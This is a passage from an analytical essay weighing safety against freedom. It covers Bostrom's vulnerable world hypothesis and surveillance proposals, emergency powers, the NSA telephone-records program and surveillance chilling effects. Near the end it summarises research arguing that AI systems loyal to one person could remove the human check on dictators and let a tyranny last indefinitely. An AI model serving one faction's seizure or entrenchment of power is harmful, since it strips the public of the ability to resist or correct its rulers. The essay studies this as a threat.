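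- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- People care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any wild story about a technology would be a reason to ban it.

These conditions fit some technologies well. If someone wants to recreate an extinct virus out of curiosity, the gain is small, the worst outcome is terrible, and a ban carries no comparable risk. The conditions are harder to apply to superintelligence. A dying patient cares a great deal about what she might gain from it, so the second condition fails for her, though perhaps not for a healthy person who is content with life as it is. And if the only effective ban required a world government with total surveillance, the ban's worst outcome might be a permanent tyranny, which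 many people would also find unacceptable. It would then be unclear which option was the cautious one, so Gardiner's principle would not clearly support either.

### Putting a price on freedom

None of these models has a term for freedom, so a restriction matters in them only if it reduces consumption or years of life. The Covid comparison has the same gap, because the 4 percent of GDP measures only lost output. People also lost the liberty to visit their parents, hold a funeral or leave home when they liked, and most of this has no effect on GDP. If those liberties were worth something, Americans gave up the equivalent of more than 4 percent of GDP.

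An economist could try to value freedom in the same way as safety, by finding out what people would pay for it. Suppose a set of controls would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person. If the losses fall equally on everyone, the controls are worth having as long as each person loses less than $10,000 worth of money and freedom combined. People can judge whether they would lose less than that without putting an exact price on freedom. Most would probably accept identity checks on buyers of DNA, and many would refuse a camera in every home.

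The same calculation can also justify treating a few people very badly. If the controls affected only one person in a thousand, they would pass the test even if each of those people lost nearly $10 million worth of freedom, almost the value the calculation gives to a life. Waldron's complaint about national totals therefore applies to this method too, and more accurate dollar values would not answer it.

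Freedom also has no single price. A young virologist might pay at most $2,000 to keep the right to study her virus, because that is all the money she has, but she might want $200,000 to give it up. Economists often find such gaps, though usually smaller ones. The lower figure applies if she must buy the right, and the higher one if she already holds it. An economist therefore has to decide who holds the right before choosing a figure, but that is often what the dispute is about. The amount people would pay also depends on their income, so a rich person's freedom would count for more than a poor person's. The value of a statistical life has the same problem, which agencies partly avoid by using one figure for everyone in the country.

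One person's freedom also benefits other people. Many people would sell their phone records for a few dollars, since they have nothing to hide. But if enough people did, journalists could no longer protect their sources, and even people who never sold anything would lose a check on their government. Surveys could in principle ask what people would pay for a free press or for protection from unchecked power, but the answers would probably reflect how people respond to strange questions more than what these things are worth.

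### If safety and freedom have no common measure

Perhaps no correct price exists. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. His test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes the better one. Suppose a country can't say whether free sale of DNA synthesizers is better or worse than a licensing scheme that makes people safer. If the two were equally good, a slightly cheaper licence would make the licensing scheme better. If the country still can't say which is better, the two were not equally good.

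Cost-benefit analysis can still rule out any policy that is worse than another for both safety and freedom. The policies that remain form the frontier, and there may be no single best policy among them. Some choices along the frontier are still easy. If requiring biologists to spend ten minutes proving their identity halved the risk of a pandemic, hardly anyone would call the choice difficult, because the biologists would lose very little. Cost-benefit analysis can identify lopsided exchanges like this one, but it may leave several policies that it can't rank.

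Defenders of pricing reply that governments put a price on freedom whether they admit it or not. If a life is worth $10 million and a country rejects a restriction that would have cost $1 million and saved one life, it has in effect valued the freedom it kept at $9 million or more. Calculating these implied prices is useful because it can show that officials value the same liberty very differently from one case to the next, but it can't show that they chose well.

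Incommensurability can also lead the country to a worse policy through a series of defensible steps. Suppose it replaces free sale with licensing, which is not clearly worse. Some years later it replaces licensing with free sale plus a long and pointless form, which is not clearly worse than licensing. The country now has its original policy plus a pointless form. To avoid this, it has to compare each new proposal with the policies it has already given up, as well as with the one in force.

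## Would a technology that lets anyone kill millions justify total surveillance?

Few people would accept a camera in every home to slightly reduce the risk of disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what they should accept if some future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. He thinks only extraordinary control could protect civilization from some such inventions, though he doesn't claim to know that one is coming.

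### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People can't un-invent a technology, so a drawn ball can't go back in the urn.

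Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The American government might have closed every physics department, but students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another.

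The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
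- **Limited global governance.** Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

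He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | How devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon before a rival does |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain from doing slight harm, and the harms add up |
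| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If five such people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons.

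### Why Bostrom thinks milder remedies could fail

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other measures. Halting technological development would require stopping invention almost everywhere, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He favours "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this can't solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

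Changing people's motives would also do little to reduce the risk from easy weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number required could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the current number is enough and half of it isn't. The chance of that is about 5 percent, because a factor of two covers about three tenths of one power of ten and the range spans six. If the range spans only three powers of ten, the reduction is 10 percent.

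Secrecy fails when other people can rediscover the idea, and control of materials fails when they are as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught. The remaining options are policing good enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. Some dangers would require both, since someone could release a pathogen from any country that lacked adequate policing. Bostrom compares a state that refused such policing out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

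### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names, to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover every direction. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until they are needed for an investigation, and other staff and programs monitor the officers.

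If the surveillance system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of the current cost. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

Waiting for the danger to appear before building the surveillance system might not work, because construction would take years, while a blogger could turn a newly published result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. On Pettit's understanding of freedom, people would still be less free, because they would depend on the restraint of whoever could switch the system on.

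Bostrom says his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. That reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conventional, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He does not judge the overall balance or conclude that anyone should build a system of total surveillance.

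### Is surveillance necessary?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with a weapon that is easy to make. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could also defeat an engineered virus. Even nuclear bombs that were easy to make might do much less damage if people lived further apart in blast-resistant buildings.

One answer is that Bostrom defines a Type 1 vulnerability as a technology that devastates civilization by default, so we are already assuming that vaccines and masks won't save us. Tabarrok replies that this makes surveillance necessary only by definition. He is right, but whether defences would arrive in time is still a factual question. Scientists may invent a vaccine months before factories can make 8 billion doses, and the attacker needs only one release. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once protection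 becomes affordable. So the case for surveillance is strongest if defences would arrive late, and it weakens as they spread.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes identifying the dangerous technologies Bostrom calls "black balls" before anyone invents them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, although each technology builds on others. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who doesn't need to know every part of a car, only how the groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail.

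Bostrom already accepts a version of this, since differential development requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous. But a map of dangerous technologies would not stop anyone from developing them, so governments would still need a way to enforce limits. It could also help attackers, who would no longer have to find those technologies themselves. And it would be least reliable for inventions nobody expects, such as Szilard's imaginary bomb. Mapping seems well worth trying for biology, where experts can already name some experiments they would rather nobody did, but it could replace surveillance only if the map were nearly complete.

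### Would it be enough?

Bostrom claims that near-perfect policing and effective global governance would together stabilize most vulnerabilities. How close to perfect the policing must be depends on the weapon. Suppose one person in a million would use it, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each tries once and the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts, about eight succeed. With bombs that each kill a million people, 8 million die, far fewer than the 1.2 billion deaths needed to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

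Suppose instead that a single release of a pathogen would kill more than 1.2 billion people. The police must then stop all 8,000 attempts. If they have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, their chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 3,000. To have a 99 percent chance, they could miss only about one attempt in a million. Even very good surveillance could therefore fail against the weapon that seems to justify it most. It would also disturb many innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would have 80,000 false alarms to investigate daily, including some involving virologists doing legitimate work.

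Tabarrok mainly doubts governments, which often fail to solve problems they have ample power to solve. Many subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that make pollution worse. He expects a world state to prioritise staying in power, which could mean crushing dissent, holding back inventions that threaten it, and seeking new weapons. Bostrom can answer that he asked for *effective* governance, and that such a state wouldn't qualify. But then his argument shows only what a good world government could do, and anyone deciding whether to create one needs to know how it would probably behave.

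Surveillance might also add to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a Chinese astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of this group, so a surveillance state could create enemies, respond with more surveillance, and create more enemies as a result.

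A novel is weak evidence for this, although Ćirković also cites scholars who have noted the morbid side of totalitarian ideologies. The effect might also be modest, judging by Bostrom's arithmetic about motives. If halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount. Repression would have to multiply that number many times to cancel a large gain from policing. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and concedes that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

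Some dangers don't involve anyone who intends harm. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that harmless technologies can accumulate until civilization depends on so many connected systems that a shock brings it down. If a system needs all its parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). For a hundred parts that each have a 1 percent chance of failing, this is 63 percent. Connections can also be hard to see. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory.

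For collapse to be global, Manheim's argument also assumes that people can't return to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up unnoticed, and that failures spread or strike together when they do occur. Engineers can design for resilience, as they have with computer networks, though mainly against the faults they expect. Manheim's hypothesis is compatible with Bostrom's, and he agrees that restricting technology and governing it globally could plausibly help. Preventive policing would not help, because there is nobody to catch. A worldwide Panopticon might even add to the fragility if public safety came to depend on one network that could break down.

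### Who would do the watching?

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, agrees that threats to human survival are security matters, but warns that treating them as *national* security could make them worse. He wants policy to protect humankind as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article whose main title is also *Existential security*, reply that somebody has to speak for humankind, and that this could be a "global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. They see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead.

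They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that make some future harm possible. Emergency powers against an army can end when the army leaves, but powers against everything that might make a disaster possible have no obvious end point, because almost any laboratory or library could contribute to one.

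Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase the potential for tyranny only in proportion to the danger. Bostrom also limits his argument to acts that nearly everyone condemns and doesn't ask for power over unpopular opinions. These replies clear him of recommending a police state, but they don't fully answer the worry about who would be in charge. He writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, and that the methods would not all have to be fully legitimate. Whoever ran the surveillance could also use the tags that detect bomb-making to find dissidents printing leaflets.

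Liedo and Rueda (2021), in *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, an article about human enhancement, call total invulnerability an impossible ideal. They regard vulnerability as inseparable from people's freedom to improve their lives, though they think we should still try to reduce it. Their argument is a good reason not to seek perfect safety, which Bostrom doesn't seek either. His definition of devastation would exclude a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The harder question is how much freedom to give up for protection against the worst events.

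### A break-even calculation

Suppose the world has a 10 percent chance of devastation this century, and total surveillance would cut it to 2 percent. Surveillance would also add a chance *t* of a lasting global tyranny, which is *w* times as bad as devastation. All these numbers are invented. Leaving aside the everyday loss of freedom, surveillance is worthwhile only if *t* × *w* is less than 8 percentage points. The table shows 8 minus *t* × *w*, so a positive number favours surveillance.

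| Added chance of tyranny (*t*) | Half as bad (*w* = 0.5) | Equally bad (*w* = 1) | 3 times as bad (*w* = 3) | 10 times as bad (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 3 | −7 | −42 |
| 10% | 3 | −2 | −22 | −92 |

Two reasonable people could easily disagree. Someone who thinks tyranny has a 2 percent chance and would be twice as bad as devastation gets 4 points and should favour surveillance. Someone who thinks it has a 4 percent chance and would be five times as bad gets 20 points and should reject surveillance.

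Nobody can measure *t* well, because no global surveillance state has existed. The record of smaller emergency powers is only a partial guide, because people could flee the countries that abused those powers, and rival countries survived as examples of a different life. Bostrom suggests ways to keep *t* low, such as a system that runs only when several independent parties consent and that shows each official only the information she needs. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. In that case *t* could be negative, and surveillance would reduce both dangers. But he admits that a careful system could also inspire less careful copies.

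The value of *w* depends partly on what counts as devastation. If 15 percent of humanity died and the rest rebuilt within a few decades, a tyranny that lasted a thousand years could easily be ten times as bad. If devastation meant extinction, many people would put *w* below 1, because they would rather their descendants live under a tyrant than not live at all. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation therefore makes his hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes lasting tyranny look worse by comparison.

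The everyday loss of freedom, unlike the tyranny, is certain. If a century of wearing the tags were a twentieth as bad as devastation, it would offset 5 of the 8 points, and *t* × *w* would have to be below 3. The starting risk matters just as much. If surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, it would still remove four fifths of the danger, but the benefit to weigh against all its harms would be only 0.8 points.

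The calculation also compares total surveillance only with doing nothing, but Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. For example, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesizer, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone. If such measures cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 with hardly any danger of tyranny, total surveillance would remove only 3 more points. It would then be worthwhile only if *t* × *w* were below 3, even before counting any everyday loss of freedom. However, partial measures work only against dangers that someone has foreseen, so they would not have prevented a bomb made from glass and a battery.

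## Do powers created for safety outlast the danger or get abused?

Nobody can measure the chance that worldwide surveillance would end in tyranny, but we know something about what happened to the many smaller powers governments have taken in the name of safety. Critics say that frightened legislators grant too much power, that officials keep it after the danger passes or find new uses for it, and that regulated firms bend the rules to their own advantage. Secrecy can then hide the results from everyone else.

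### Panic

*Accommodating emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) describes the panic theory, which holds that frightened people support unwise and excessive measures. Its supporters therefore want judges to protect rights as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. But people who want more security after an attack may simply have learned from it that they were in more danger than they thought. Posner and Vermeule (2004) made this point in a reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet, attributing support for moderate restrictions to "a simple recalculation of costs". *Accommodating emergencies* also argues that people who really are panicking are unlikely to restrain their own fear.

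*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) compares what governments requested after the attacks on New York, Washington and London with what legislators gave them.

| Law | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| US authorization of force, September 2001 | Force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression | Force against those behind the attacks and those who harboured them |
| Patriot Act, October 2001 | Indefinite detention of foreigners without judicial review | Seven days' detention, with judicial review |
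| UK Terrorism Act 2006 | 90 days' detention of terrorism suspects | 28 days |

He argues that urgency and fear help the opposition as well as the executive, because a government in a hurry has to make concessions. The results are therefore unpredictable but not biased towards too much power. He also cites the economist Matthew Kahn's finding that American legislators were less likely to support environmental bills that followed notorious disasters, partly because those bills were extreme.

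These cases show that a frightened legislature can still limit the powers it grants. They don't show that it grants the right amount of power, since governments often ask for more than they expect to get, as Vermeule acknowledges. Governments also sometimes act without asking the legislature. From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Most members of Congress didn't know about the program, so Congress had no chance to bargain over it.

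### The ratchet

According to the ratchet theory, governments gain powers in each emergency and keep some of them afterward, so the next emergency starts from a higher level. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would let powers grow but stop them from shrinking. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and point out that individual rights have also expanded.

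A safety power may outlast the danger because voters will blame a minister who repeals it if an attack follows, whether or not the power would have stopped the attack, while few will thank her for the freedom she restored. An agency that has hired staff to use the power will also defend it. Governments sometimes cut powers back despite these pressures. Britain allowed police to hold terrorism suspects without charge for up to 7 days in 2000, 14 in 2003 and 28 in 2006, then reduced the limit to 14 in 2011, still twice what it had been in 2000. In the United States, the most controversial parts of the Patriot Act were set to expire at the end of 2005, but Vermeule notes that Congress later made most of them permanent with slight changes.

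David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, disputes Posner and Vermeule's view in *No Reason to Believe*, his 2008 review of their book, and argues that history gives good grounds for distrust. The United States imprisoned people for opposing the First World War and interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second, and few people now defend either policy. In the two years after September 2001 it detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals as a precaution, and by Cole's count none stood convicted of a terrorist crime. He expects such mistakes because governments put the heaviest burdens on foreigners and minorities, who have few votes.

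Vermeule's own evidence partly supports Cole. Congress narrowed the authorization of force mainly to protect its role in decisions about war, rather than to protect civil liberties. It did limit the detention of foreigners, but the government held most of the 5,000 detainees under existing immigration law, so the limit did little for them.

Cole, however, thinks the law can also move back toward freedom. Judges often rule against a policy once the danger has faded, and their rulings restrict the next government. In 1969, for example, the Supreme Court protected political advocacy unless it is likely to cause imminent lawbreaking, and after 2001 the government did not repeat the mass prosecutions of war critics. This looks more like repeated overreaction with some learning in between than a ratchet. Still, the rulings come too late to spare the people whom the government has already imprisoned.

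### New uses and new beneficiaries

Officials can also use a power for new purposes without any change in the law. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and wartime security. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the records by 1950, and police routinely asked to see people's cards. In 1951, judges upheld the conviction of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his card, but criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government abolished the cards in 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended.

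The telephone program is a more extreme case. Section 215 of the Patriot Act lets the FBI obtain business records that are relevant to an investigation. From 2006, a secret court let the NSA use it to collect nearly all the calling records of certain telephone companies every day. The Board concluded that the law didn't allow this, for four reasons. The records weren't connected to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. The government had to interpret "relevant" to cover almost every call in the country. The companies had to hand over records that didn't exist yet when the court issued its order. And the law authorized only the FBI, not the NSA, to collect records.

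The new beneficiary of regulation may be the industry itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. Each established firm gains a lot when a rule keeps out competitors, while each customer loses only a little, so the firms lobby harder. The American Civil Aeronautics Board was supposed to prevent ruinous competition between airlines, which many people feared would make flying unsafe. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start major scheduled airlines and approved none. Capture is another cause of the ratchet, because firms will fight to keep a rule that protects them. But they don't always succeed. Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978 and closed the Board a few years later.

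Capture can also make control too weak. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators faulted the aviation regulator for leaving too much of the safety certification to Boeing. For DNA synthesizers, both problems could occur together. Large suppliers might welcome paperwork that a small rival can't afford, while persuading officials not to test their screening too hard. Customers would have less choice and the public would be no safer.

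### Secrecy

Sagar thinks that psychological and legal explanations miss a structural reason why democracies balance safety and freedom badly. A country has to judge how serious a threat is and what restrictions it requires. It also has to judge how much harm publishing the facts behind that first judgement would do. The executive alone makes the second judgement, so, as with the curfew Sagar imagines, nobody else can make the first with all the facts. Citizens who suspect the executive of exaggerating have to ask it for the facts they would need to check its claims.

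The usual remedies depend on the same facts. A cost-benefit analysis of invading Iraq in 2003 would have been only as good as the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Bruce Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on oversight committees, with access to every document. Sagar replies that officials could still mislead the committees, which tend to defer to the executive in a crisis. A committee with full access would also become a new gatekeeper that citizens couldn't check. Sagar therefore expects democracies to discover many mistakes only in retrospect, if the executive ever releases the evidence.

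The telephone program fits this account well. President Bush renewed it every 30 to 45 days until 2006, then the court did so about every 90 days, for a total of at least 65 renewals by January 2014. An expiry date is supposed to force a fresh look, but the judges heard only the government's side. The court issued no opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, after NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked its existence. The oversight board that might have objected earlier had no members from early 2008 to August 2012.

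### What the telephone program achieved

The NSA collected the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not their content, and kept the records for five years. Once one of 22 officials found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could reach about a million people.

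The Board held classified briefings, read secret court opinions and watched a demonstration of the system. It did not find "a single instance" in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mostly duplicated the FBI's work or showed that foreign plots had no American connection. Yet officials had said in 2013 that the NSA's surveillance programs had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events.

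Seven years is a short time to judge protection against rare events. A program with a 1 in 20 chance each year of stopping an attack would have a 70 percent chance of stopping none in seven years. Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the program. The majority's case is still strong. Besides the lack of a foiled plot, it rests on the fact that investigators had used the program many times and rarely learned anything new from it.

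The Board saw no evidence of bad faith or misconduct, and attributed the NSA's breaches of the rules to the program's complexity and huge scale. Anyone who judged the program only by officials' intentions would have missed that it was ineffective and, in the Board's view, illegal.

Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to request them for particular targets. This smaller program cost more than $100 million over three years, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that errors in the data kept recurring despite considerable efforts to fix them. The *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* records that the NSA suspended the program and decommissioned its equipment. Congress had kept Section 215 and one other Patriot Act power temporary in 2006, and it let Section 215 lapse in March 2020.

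The government gave up this power and even dismantled the system behind it, which Posner and Vermeule can fairly cite as evidence against the ratchet theory. But giving it up took more than 18 years and Snowden's leak, for which the government charged him with espionage. The power was also easy to give up by the end because the program was expensive and didn't work. A program that worked well, or that helped whoever was in office, would have had more defenders.

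### Do people read less when they feel watched?

The Board also expected the program to discourage lawful activity, such as talking to a journalist or joining a controversial group. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested for a similar effect on Wikipedia readers. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Snowden's disclosures came in June 2013, a little over halfway through that period.

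Average monthly views fell about 19 percent, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Since readership might have been changing anyway, Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures. The gap between the lines was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. An earlier study had found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 percent.

In Penney's data, the article on Hamas usually got about 135,000 views a month, but it got 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel was fighting in Gaza. Two such months can distort a trend line, so Penney reported results with and without them. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a generally favourable review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, notes that he counted only views from desktop computers, which readers were gradually replacing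 with phones. The shift to phones could explain a slow decline, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden drop in one month. Penney also compared the articles with other popular ones and with Wikipedia as a whole, but he had no true control group because the disclosures reached everyone at once.

The dispute continued in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Justice Department asked a statistician to examine Penney's methods, and the *Salzberg Declaration* criticised them. In the *Second Penney Declaration*, Penney replied that the statistician relied mainly on looking at graphs, including separate lines for different articles, when formal tests were available. No court settled the question, and in 2021 an appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal because hearing it would have required disclosing state secrets.

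It also isn't certain that fear caused the drop. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), below the midpoint. Reading probably did fall suddenly, and fear is a plausible cause, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is close to a third, surveillance restricts people whom no official ever contacts, and counting searches or arrests will miss most of the freedom they lose.

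### Emergency powers in many countries

Finding out whether emergency powers usually help requires looking beyond single programs. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions using an index of how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. They then looked at what happened after natural disasters.

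Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, for disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the result about deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But badly governed countries may both write such constitutions and handle disasters badly, so the study doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that governments given more power in a crisis generally use it to save lives.

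### A tyranny that nobody can remove

All these powers belonged to governments that people could vote out, sue or outlive. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would happen if they couldn't. Totalitarian governments have often softened after a leader died, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. They have also had to compete with freer and richer countries, which their own elites could see. Caplan thinks technology could prevent the softening, if rulers could live much longer or screen their successors for loyalty, and that a world government would remove the competition.

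Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they show why he worries about people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would combine the two changes Caplan fears, better technology for control and a single authority.

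The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would survive, but it would lose nearly all its prospects of a good future, just as it would by dying out. Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, so a regime that falls after fifty years doesn't qualify, however brutal it is.

Recent work suggests that AI could make such lock-in easier. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI systems able to do these jobs would remove that check, especially if they were loyal to one person. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that a regime with AI and no outside rival could in principle last for millions of years. It could store its goals digitally,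 keep many copies to correct errors, and have AI systems enforce those goals without ageing or drifting from them. This conclusion assumes that people learn to make AI systems reliably loyal, which they can't yet do, and that one group gains control of the whole world.

A government that can silence criticism can also suppress warnings of danger. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, tens of millions of people died while local officials reported harvests that didn't exist and nobody could safely publish the truth. Some tyrannies might keep people physically safe and deprive them only of freedom, but the record is not encouraging.

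Whether controls make people safer overall depends partly on how long they last. Suppose a danger exists for 30 years, and strict controls reduce each year's chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but add 0.02 points to each year's chance of a permanent tyranny, which we treat as equally bad. Over the 30 years, the controls remove 3 points of risk and add 0.6, a net reduction of 2.4. If they stay in force after the danger has passed, they keep adding 0.02 points a year and remove nothing, so another 120 years would cancel the reduction. If AI raised the added chance of tyranny to 0.05 points a year, the net reduction would be only 1.5 points, and another 30 years would cancel it.

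## Can too much control raise the risk of catastrophe by slowing progress?

Control can make people less safe, even if nobody abuses it, by preventing discoveries that would have protected them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Searching for Safety* (1988), mostly about ordinary dangers such as chemicals and accidents. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have since built a mathematical model that supports a similar conclusion about extinction.

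### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky compared two strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent harm. Under resilience, many people try new things on a small scale, and society recovers from their mistakes and learns from them. He accused regulators of demanding "trial without error", which means allowing nothing new until someone has shown it is harmless.

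He started from two premises, and *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a mostly critical review, readily accepts both. The first is that nobody can be certain what a new technology will do, and the second is that the same object often brings both safety and harm. A DNA synthesizer, for example, can help make a vaccine or a virus, so a ban could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

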